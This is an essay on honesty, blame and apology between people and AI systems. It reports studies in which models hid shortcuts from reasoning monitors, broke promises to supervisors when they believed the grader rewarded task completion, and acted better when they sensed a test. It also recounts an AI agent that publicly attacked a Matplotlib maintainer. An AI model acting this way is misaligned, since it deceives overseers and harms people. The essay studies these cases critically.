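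According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

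Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was reforming. The model need not have intended to hide anything, since a penalty can simply make certain words less likely. But the result is much the same for its supervisors. A hospital that penalised its booking agent for writing "I'll say there's nothing, to finish sooner" might get an agent that no longer wrote this but still said there was nothing. The hospital would also have lost its best evidence of why the agent said so. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, to keep that reasoning useful.

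A model can also behave well for a reason that has nothing to do with morality. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training teaches models to do what their developers intend or what earns a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. The two are hard to tell apart because a good grader rewards what the developers intend. To change what the models believed about the grader, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse.

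Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it could not finish its task without it. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40 | 24 |
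| Later | 87 | 9 |

The later version looks more honest than the earlier one if we consider only its behaviour when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. In those cases it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. But its honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought would score well.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and o3 is no longer a recent model, so the figures do not describe the systems people use now. The method still matters because it shows why it is hard to test whether an improvement extends to new cases. A model that optimises for its grader's approval will do well in new cases too, as long as it believes they are being graded. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model out of some misconduct may change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

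The newest models cheat much less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. This improvement in behaviour is welcome to anyone who relies on these models. But a model that understands why cheating defeats the purpose of a task could get the same score as one that has learned to expect tests for cheating.

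### Teaching the reasons

Some developers now try to teach models the reasons for good conduct as well as the conduct itself. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and trains them on it. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains what Anthropic hopes Claude will value and why. Anthropic argues that narrow rules can teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this does the person no good, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people, and apply that lesson elsewhere.

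OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around a handful of values. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to train models on why its principles matter.

Teaching a model the reasons for a correction, if it works, addresses the weakness of scores, which don't convey those reasons. A booking system that had learned why patients need the truth should be able to respond appropriately about test results without any examples, and to defend its honesty. But the training makes that defence harder to interpret as evidence, because a model trained on a developer's arguments can repeat them whether or not they influence its decisions. Anthropic acknowledges this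 problem when it writes that Claude's endorsement of the constitution is not strong evidence that the constitution is right, because training on the document shaped the endorsement. A model would provide better evidence by answering an objection that the document never considers, or by finding a mistake in the document and explaining it.

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained o3 to reason about a short set of written principles against covert misconduct before it acted. Its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which made it behave better. Højmark and colleagues report from the same study that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders while it was learning.

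That study does not separate the effect of the reasons from that of the rules. A developer could separate them by training two copies of a booking system on the same honest replies and giving only one copy the reasons for honesty. If both copies did equally well on appointments, but the copy with the reasons did much better in the pharmacy, it would have learned something from the reasons that the examples did not provide. The developer should then repeat the comparison after changing what the copies believe about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. If a copy stayed honest in the pharmacy even when it believed that the grader preferred quick answers, that would be good evidence that it had improved.

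### Huxley's clock and the freedom to fall

Even when developers train a model on reasons, they change it without presenting an argument and waiting to see whether it agrees. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a change of this kind could make people morally better.

In 1870 the biologist T. H. Huxley said that if some great power offered to make him always think what is true and do what is right, he would accept at once, even if it meant becoming a sort of clock, wound up every morning. The only freedom he cared about was the freedom to do right. The offer is more attractive than it may sound, because it includes thinking what is true as well as acting rightly. A machine that understood why its actions were right would be quite different from one that merely performed them.

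Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave the idea a modern form in 2008. They argued that technology is making it easier for a few people to kill millions, and that scientists should look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. The philosopher John Harris objected that this would threaten the "freedom to fall", his term for a freedom described in *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made human beings able to stand but free to fall. Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing what one could not have avoided doing. He also points out that feelings don't suit every situation. A strong aversion to violence is usually good, but sometimes only violence will stop a murderer, and it takes reasoning to know when. He would therefore improve people mainly by improving how they think, through education and argument.

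Persson and Savulescu replied that people who are already kind and fair are no less free than others, so making more people like them would not take anyone's freedom away. They also imagined the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. It ignores minor wrongs such as small lies, but when someone is about to commit murder, it changes his mind, and he believes he changed it himself. People who never intend anything terrible act for their own reasons, because the machine, like Black in Frankfurt's example, never has to intervene. Persson and Savulescu accept that the would-be murderer loses some freedom, but think the loss is justified.

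Whether or not the God Machine is worth having, it does not make the murderer a better man. His change of mind would not outlast the machine or extend to cruelties that the machine ignores, and if someone asked him why he had spared his victim, he would have to make up a reason. A hospital could build something similar for its booking agent by adding a filter that replaces every false reply with a true one. Patients would be better off, and the hospital might be wrong not to install it, but the agent would be no more honest than before.

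Other interventions also bypass a person's reasoning but improve it. Thomas Douglas, who defends some forms of biomedical moral enhancement, gives the example of someone with a strong aversion to a particular racial group. Suppose a drug could weaken this aversion, which makes him judge people unfairly even though he knows he shouldn't. The drug doesn't offer him an argument, but after taking it he can see a job applicant's merits and explain why he was unfair to earlier ones. He has improved because he now acts on good reasons that he previously could not take into account.

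It therefore matters more whether the new conduct depends on the system's grasp of reasons than whether reasoning produced the change. This helps the case for machines, because a developer cannot persuade a system that does not yet respond to reasons, just as parents cannot persuade a baby. If training enables a reasons-responsive machine to notice that a patient is relying on its reply, and the machine is honest with her for that reason, the training has worked like Douglas's drug. If the training only made the phrase "nothing earlier" less likely, it has worked more like the filter.

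A machine that responds to reasons without being bound to follow them can fail as a person does when he sees what he ought to do and doesn't do it, so there is a reply if Harris objects that the trained machine is still not free to fall. If the machine became so honest that it would never seriously consider a lie, that would not count against it, just as being predictable does not count against an honest clerk.

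In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that the contrast between training machines and reasoning with people is exaggerated. In one example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match, and his friend resents it. According to Gogoshin, the resentment gives the man a reason to keep his promises, which is to avoid the sting of other people's disapproval. It does not give him the reason he ought to have acted on, because he already knew that he had made a promise. Gogoshin concludes that by blaming one another, "we are programming one another" to behave well rather than to act for moral reasons. If that is all people require of each other, a robot that reliably follows moral rules could be responsible enough to belong to the moral community.

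Blame often does work like this, and the clerk who is honest only on recorded calls is one result. But blame can also help people give enough weight to a reason they already know. Emma knew that Miss Bates was poor before Mr Knightley said so, and his criticism made her see what that meant for her joke. The man at the bar may also have known that he had promised, without picturing his friend carrying a sofa downstairs alone. An angry friend who mentions the sofa helps him picture this as well as making him feel bad. Gogoshin allows that blame can indirectly affect people's grasp of moral reasons, and this seems to be an important part of how people improve.

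A rational agent can also take criticism in this way, so its developer has a choice that the developer of the fixed program lacks. The developer could retrain the agent without discussing the lie, and the agent might well become more honest. But an agent that already has standards might have explained the lie, for instance by saying that its instructions rewarded short conversations so heavily that honest replies counted against it. If the developer puts the patient's complaint to the agent first, the developer may learn that the instructions need correcting too.

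## What an honest relationship would require

A developer might ask its booking agent to respond to a patient's complaint after deciding to retrain the agent regardless of its response. The agent may write a careful answer, but nobody will consider it. People do this to one another too, as when a manager invites staff to discuss a decision he has already made. The invitation is dishonest because he talks as if he might change his mind.

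P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, distinguished two attitudes towards people that help to explain what is wrong here. Someone who takes the participant attitude deals with the other person as a party to a relationship, and so is open to resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which are reactions to that person's good will, ill will or indifference. If someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. Someone who takes the objective attitude sees the other person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude.

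Strawson thinks that if your attitude to a man is wholly objective, you can fight him, talk to him and even negotiate with him, but you "can at most pretend to quarrel, or to reason, with him." This is plausibly because reasoning with someone involves being prepared to learn from the answer. When Emma said that Miss Bates was ridiculous as well as good, Mr Knightley granted it. Someone who was only managing Emma would have treated her reply as a clue about what to try next.

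People can mix the two attitudes. They sometimes take the objective attitude towards normal adults, to escape the strain of involvement or to decide on a policy, though Strawson doubts that anyone could do this with everybody for long. Taking it towards machines is much easier. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes Tollon's argument that people can take an objective attitude towards AI systems without losing their ability to attribute responsibility. That would be a consistent policy, but anyone who adopts it should also stop reproaching chatbots, or admit that the reproaches are for show.

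### Arguing and steering

The objective attitude is the correct one to take toward the fixed program. A patient who types "How could you?" into it isn't deceiving anyone, but she isn't reasoning with it either. The honest thing to do is report the fault and take her complaint to the hospital.

A rational agent is at the other extreme. Suppose a manager discovers that the hospital's agent is more careful with the truth if its instructions include an invented story about a patient who died after a false reply. The agent could have followed the real argument for honesty, but the manager uses the story because it works faster. This is manipulation, even though it makes the agent more honest with patients.

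Steering a rational agent is manipulative when it replaces an argument that somebody could have given and works only because the agent does not know what is going on. The manager's story meets both conditions, but an openly announced check on the agent's replies meets neither. Hospitals similarly record their clerks' telephone calls, and this is fair if the clerks know about it and can object.

The reasons-responsive machine is harder to classify. When a patient tells it that she is about to borrow money for an operation, and it tells her about Thursday because of this, she has really given it a reason. But she may be pretending if she demands that it feel ashamed. Strawson describes a similar mixture in how parents treat young children, who are still becoming capable of adult relationships. A father who solemnly tells a two-year-old that she has been unkind is partly training her and partly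 talking to her as the person she will soon be. Strawson calls such exchanges rehearsals, which gradually turn into real performances.

The comparison fits a developer's criticism better than a patient's. A developer can use criticism to help a machine get better at recognising reasons, so there may be something to rehearse for. The machine normally retains nothing from a patient's reproach after the conversation ends.

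She usually won't know which kind of system she is dealing with. She can still be honest by saying only what is true in every case, for example, "That message was false. There was a free appointment on Thursday, and I nearly borrowed money because you told me there wasn't." If the system is a fixed program, this is an accurate fault report for whoever reads the log. A reasons-responsive machine can use the information, and a rational agent can recognise the complaint. She should also read the reply with an open mind, since the system might have an explanation she hasn't thought of.

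### What the system should say about itself

The system should not profess remorse or understanding that it lacks, as chatbots often do. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes asking ChatGPT, in a new conversation, to apologise for advice about hiring a giraffe. ChatGPT apologised, though it had never given such advice. It also apologised for telling the blogger to plant radishes too late, explained that it had used timings better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to do better. The post concludes that such apologies are meaningless improvisation. That is a fair description of these two, because there was nothing to apologise for, but they do not rule out a better apology from a system with a record of its own mistake.

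Companies have a reason to make machines apologise, whether or not the apologies mean anything. Stedtler and Leventi cite research in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves for mistakes to robots that blamed the person or the team. They also cite a study in which male participants preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices. A designer who followed these preferences would produce a machine that apologised because customers liked it, and would reinforce an unpleasant expectation about women.

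Honesty requires more than avoiding false statements. N. G. Laskowski, whose argument MINT's *Book Chapter* summarises, thinks conversational AI should be honest and not merely truthful, and explains honesty in terms of living up to people's expectations. Suppose the booking system writes "I have passed on your complaint", but the complaint goes to a file that nobody opens. The sentence is true, but the patient will expect somebody to read what she wrote.

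An honest reply might be: "There was an appointment on Thursday, and I should not have told you otherwise. I have corrected your record. I will not remember this conversation, so please ring the bookings office if you want someone to look into it." This leaves out both "I feel terrible", which the system has no good grounds for saying, and "I am only a machine and feel nothing", which goes beyond what anyone has shown, at least about the more sophisticated systems.

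### What the maker should not promise

A maker misleads people if it presents its product as bearing responsibility that the product cannot bear. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr argues that the more people humanise AI systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility. A hospital that tells patients "Holly takes full responsibility for your booking" invites them to turn to Holly when something goes wrong, but Holly has no money, no job to lose and perhaps no record of them.

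One participant in the forum discussion *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues on similar grounds that language models cannot be responsible for anything, because they cannot make amends or pay penalties, nobody can rely on their testimony, and they do not persist as one coherent thing. This is too sweeping, since an agent that can correct a patient's record can make some amends, and a person with no money can be responsible for a debt. But the list is a good guide to what a maker should not promise on a system's behalf.

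Fenoglio denies that language models make commitments and concludes that only people are accountable in exchanges with them. Even if a rational agent could answer for its own reasons, its maker would mislead the patient by implying that this ability settled what the hospital owed her.

Makers can also mislead people in the opposite direction. A company might advertise a companion as someone who cares about its customers, then tell a court that it sells a text generator. It should describe the product to customers in terms it would repeat to a judge.

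### Anger as a control

Users can be dishonest too. Suppose the patient has heard that chatbots try harder when people seem furious, so she types in capitals although she is perfectly calm. Her anger is a control, like a lever. Strawson objects to theories that treat blame only as a way of regulating behaviour, because he thinks our practices of blaming "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them." Her capitals express nothing. (If she really is furious, typing in capitals may be futile, but it isn't dishonest.)

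If the system is a rational agent, her staged rage deceives it about how badly it has treated her, which it has reason to care about. If it is a reasons-responsive machine, it is less clear that she wrongs it, but she may not get what she wants. Under pressure, models have changed their answers to moral questions for the worse almost as often as for the better. Her anger could easily lead the system to replace an accurate reply with a comforting one. Stedtler and Leventi also cite evidence that the way people treat robots can carry over to how they treat other people, which is a reason not to make a habit of staged rages.

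Treating compliance as agreement is also dishonest, or at least careless. If a user writes "Admit that you lied to me" and the system does, she has learned little, because a system that only placates people would do the same. A manager who reports that "the system agrees with our policy" after instructing it to agree makes the same mistake.

### The apology of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun apologised for something it really had done. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work for days using a computer's ordinary tools. It had submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the change made one operation 36% faster.

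Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, closed the request without accepting it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers had set the task aside for new human programmers to learn from. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, which Willison (2026) describes as accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In *Two Hours of War*, it described the dispute as a public battle. Later the same day it published an apology, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026).

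For Strawson, to ask for forgiveness is to acknowledge that other people could properly resent the attitude one showed, and to repudiate that attitude for the future. *AI Apology* (2024) holds that an apology involves attributing responsibility, explaining what happened and adapting future behaviour. *Reconciliation* distinguishes recognising that one acted wrongly from regretting how things turned out. A doctor who chose the best treatment on the evidence may be sorry that the patient died of an unforeseeable allergy, but has nothing to apologise for.

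The agent acknowledged the wrong well. It wrote that it had "crossed a line" and that its response had been "personal and unfair". It accepted that maintainers set limits for good reasons and that it should have asked for clarification. It also avoided the common hedge of being sorry if anyone had taken offence. But it did not name Shambaugh in the apology or withdraw any particular claim, although Shambaugh says the attack contained obvious factual errors.

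Its explanation was weaker. The agent promised to read projects' policies before contributing, which would have prevented the rejected request but not the attack. It didn't explain why it had attacked a person. Its anonymous operator later published the file of instructions that set its personality, which probably provides part of the answer. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech. The agent may have added some of these lines itself, since it could edit the file. Either way, an apology that mentioned them would have explained much more.

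It is also doubtful whether the agent accepted responsibility. In the apology it wrote "I" throughout and made no excuses, but Shambaugh quotes a later comment in which it argued that it could only operate within the parameters it was given. It also argued there that a boss who gives guidance only after the event bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand. That seems backwards, because someone who sets an agent loose without guidance has been more careless. Shambaugh found the comment confused and did not put much weight on it.

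Repudiating an attitude requires some continuity. According to its instructions, the agent started each session fresh and its files were its memory. The version of its personality file that the operator published still included an instruction not to stand down, and nothing about keeping to the work and leaving people out of it. The agent may have recorded its resolution elsewhere, and Shambaugh notes that it made no further attacks. This is some evidence of a change, but the evidence would be stronger if someone else had rejected its work just as firmly and it had stayed polite.

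The worst failing was that the attack stayed online after the apology. It was still doing harm, because about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, especially where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog. Removing the post would have been an acceptable remedy, but so would a retraction at the top, which would have protected both Shambaugh's reputation and the record. Shambaugh later asked GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, to preserve the agent's account as a public record. If a person apologised for an article and left it up uncorrected, we would doubt that they meant it, and we can doubt this apology for the same reason without first deciding whether a machine can be sorry.

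It is not certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that it wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it was unclear whether the bot or its human creator wrote the apology. The operator said they responded to the bad feedback only by telling the agent that it "should act more professional". If that message came before the apology, the agent may have apologised merely to follow the instruction. If the operator wrote the apology in the agent's name, they avoided having to apologise themselves.

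*Chatbot apologies* (2025) offers a more general reason for doubt. It argues that chatbots can manage only rote apologies, of the "sorry for any inconvenience" kind, because they lack the capacities that apologising requires. It contrasts these with Nick Smith's categorical apology, an ideal in which the wrongdoer accepts responsibility sincerely and without conditions, but it accepts that an apology can be genuine without meeting every part of that ideal. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) points out that chatbots' apologies are not scripted and can include details of the situation, so they can look more like empathic or explanatory apologies. Rathbun's apology was more specific than a rote one. It mostly lacked action, which an agent with access to its own blog could have taken.

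On Strawson's account, forgiving someone means accepting their repudiation of the attitude they showed and giving up one's resentment. After the attack, Shambaugh explained the project's policy to the agent at length and offered it grace, but also wrote that responsibility lay with whoever had deployed it. This seems a reasonable way to treat a system whose nature is unclear, because it gave the agent reasons in case it could use them and still held the operator responsible. But unless the agent had a will that Shambaugh could resent, "grace" meant only leniency, such as not banning it immediately. Shambaugh could forgive the operator in the full sense, but the operator stayed anonymous, let the agent run for six days after the attack and offered what Shambaugh called a half-hearted apology.

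A human apology in the same affair went better. In its coverage, the news site Ars Technica attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh criticised the wording of the retraction but thought the system had worked, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with and the site had a reputation to win back.

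### Whether people owe a system the truth

If AI systems should be honest with people, should people be honest with them? Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* observes that people currently lie to AI systems routinely to test them. The invented patient requests described earlier would be lies of this kind if the system took them to be real.

Lukas Finnveden made the best-known proposal for limiting such deception in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025). Finnveden's main concern is practical. Developers may one day create an AI whose goals conflict with theirs and want to offer it a deal, such as a payment for evidence of what it is really after. But developers control what the AI sees and remembers, and they constantly put it in made-up situations, so it would have every reason to think that the offer was another test. Finnveden therefore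 suggests three policies, which a company could combine:

- **No deception about deals:** the company lists the situations in which it might want to negotiate honestly with an AI, never lies in them, and never stages fake versions of them.
- **An honesty string:** the company chooses a particular sequence of characters and never lies to a model in a conversation that contains it. It blocks ordinary users from entering the sequence.
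- **Compensation:** if an AI helps people at some cost to its own interests, especially because they deceived it, the company later tries to make up the loss. It would have to save the model's weights and other records to work out what it owed.

Most testing could continue under these policies. Finnveden thinks a company may still tempt its models with fake opportunities to misbehave, and could avoid deceiving them, strictly speaking, by telling them in advance that some of what they see will be false. Shops do something similar when they tell staff to expect mystery shoppers but don't say when. A hospital could do the same with its booking agent, but the agent might then behave well only because any patient could be a tester.

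Redwood Research also published Finnveden's assessments of some past experiments. In one, researchers put a model in a situation much like a real negotiation and did not follow through even when the model confessed. Finnveden recommends against repeating this. In another, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal for revealing its disagreement with its training, and kept the main promises. Finnveden praises this but notes that the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained the model. A disclaimer could have said that some of what the model had been told was inaccurate, but that these particular promises would be kept.

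The compensation policy may give an AI a reason to cooperate, but it does not make the deception honest. If a hospital lies to a clerk and later pays for the damage, it has still lied to him. It is also hard to know what would compensate a system if nobody knows whether it has interests. Finnveden acknowledges that companies would first need to learn much more about what AIs want, if anything.

These are mostly reasons to be honest with a system that has something to offer, and they do not require the participant attitude. Strawson allows that people can negotiate with someone they view wholly objectively, and two hostile governments may keep their word to each other for purely practical reasons. Finnveden also mentions a moral reason, that AIs may have interests that matter in their own right. It would then be especially bad to beg an AI to trust one's good intentions and immediately betray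 it.

Another reason to be honest with the system applies even if it has no interests. Suppose the hospital tells its agent that no appointments have been cancelled, because it wants to keep Thursday free, and the agent passes this on to a patient. The hospital has used an honest agent to deceive the patient. The more reliably the agent tells patients what it believes, the more the truth of what they hear depends on the hospital's honesty. This applies to both a reasons-responsive machine and a rational agent. In a way it applies even to the fixed program, since false data will produce false messages, though nobody can lie to a program that believes nothing.

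### Trust, reliance and friendship

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Trusting someone means depending on their good will, which makes it possible for them to betray you. Kant's neighbours could use his punctual daily walk as a clock, but they were relying only on his habits. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

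On this distinction, a patient can rely on the fixed program but not trust it. She can rely on a reasons-responsive machine for more, since it adjusts to what matters in her case, but trust would be misplaced if it has no good will towards her. A rational agent committed to telling patients the truth is at least a candidate for trust. A hospital that advertises a "trusted assistant" should consider which of these it is offering. Publishing how many of the assistant's replies turn out to be false would often be more honest than calling it trusted.

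Baier also proposed that a relationship of trust is morally sound, roughly, if it would survive each party's knowing what the other is relying on. If the patient trusts Holly because Holly seems to have unlimited time for her, and would stop if she learned that the hospital rewards short conversations, the relationship fails this test. The test seems a better standard for makers than merely avoiding false statements, because it also covers a friendly name and a warm manner.

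John Danaher, who works on the ethics of technology, thinks people can have more than this with a machine. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), Danaher argues that we can't look inside a human friend's mind, so we judge that friends care about us from how they consistently behave. If a robot behaved the same way just as consistently, Danaher thinks we would have no good reason to deny that it was a friend.

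Danaher applied the same idea to deception in *Robot Betrayal* (2020). He argues that a robot that consistently acts fond of someone is not deceiving them about its feelings, because consistent behaviour is the only ground anyone has for attributing feelings. The serious danger is a robot that hides something it can do, for example by turning its head away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Danaher thinks this can amount to betrayal.

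Critics reply that behaviour is only evidence of friendship. Sven Nyholm argues that people value what they take to be behind a friend's behaviour, and Alexis Elder compares robot companions to counterfeit coins, which may pass for money without being money. Danaher can answer that a counterfeit is detectable in principle, whereas the imagined robot would never behave differently from a friend. But Jilles Smids points out that people also know how robots are made, and this knowledge affects what they can infer from a robot's behaviour. If a company trained a companion to write "I missed you" because customers who read it renew their subscriptions, that training is a good explanation of the message, and it doesn't require the companion to have missed anyone.

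I think Smids's objection is the strongest, because he accepts that behaviour is evidence and asks what best explains it. His objection doesn't rule out friendship with every possible machine, since processes that had nothing to do with kindness also shaped people to be affectionate. Danaher's standard is also more demanding than it sounds, because a friend who apologised for attacking you in public but left the attack where everyone could read it would not be behaving consistently like a friend. So even someone who judges machines only by what they do has reason to reject Rathbun's apology as it stood.
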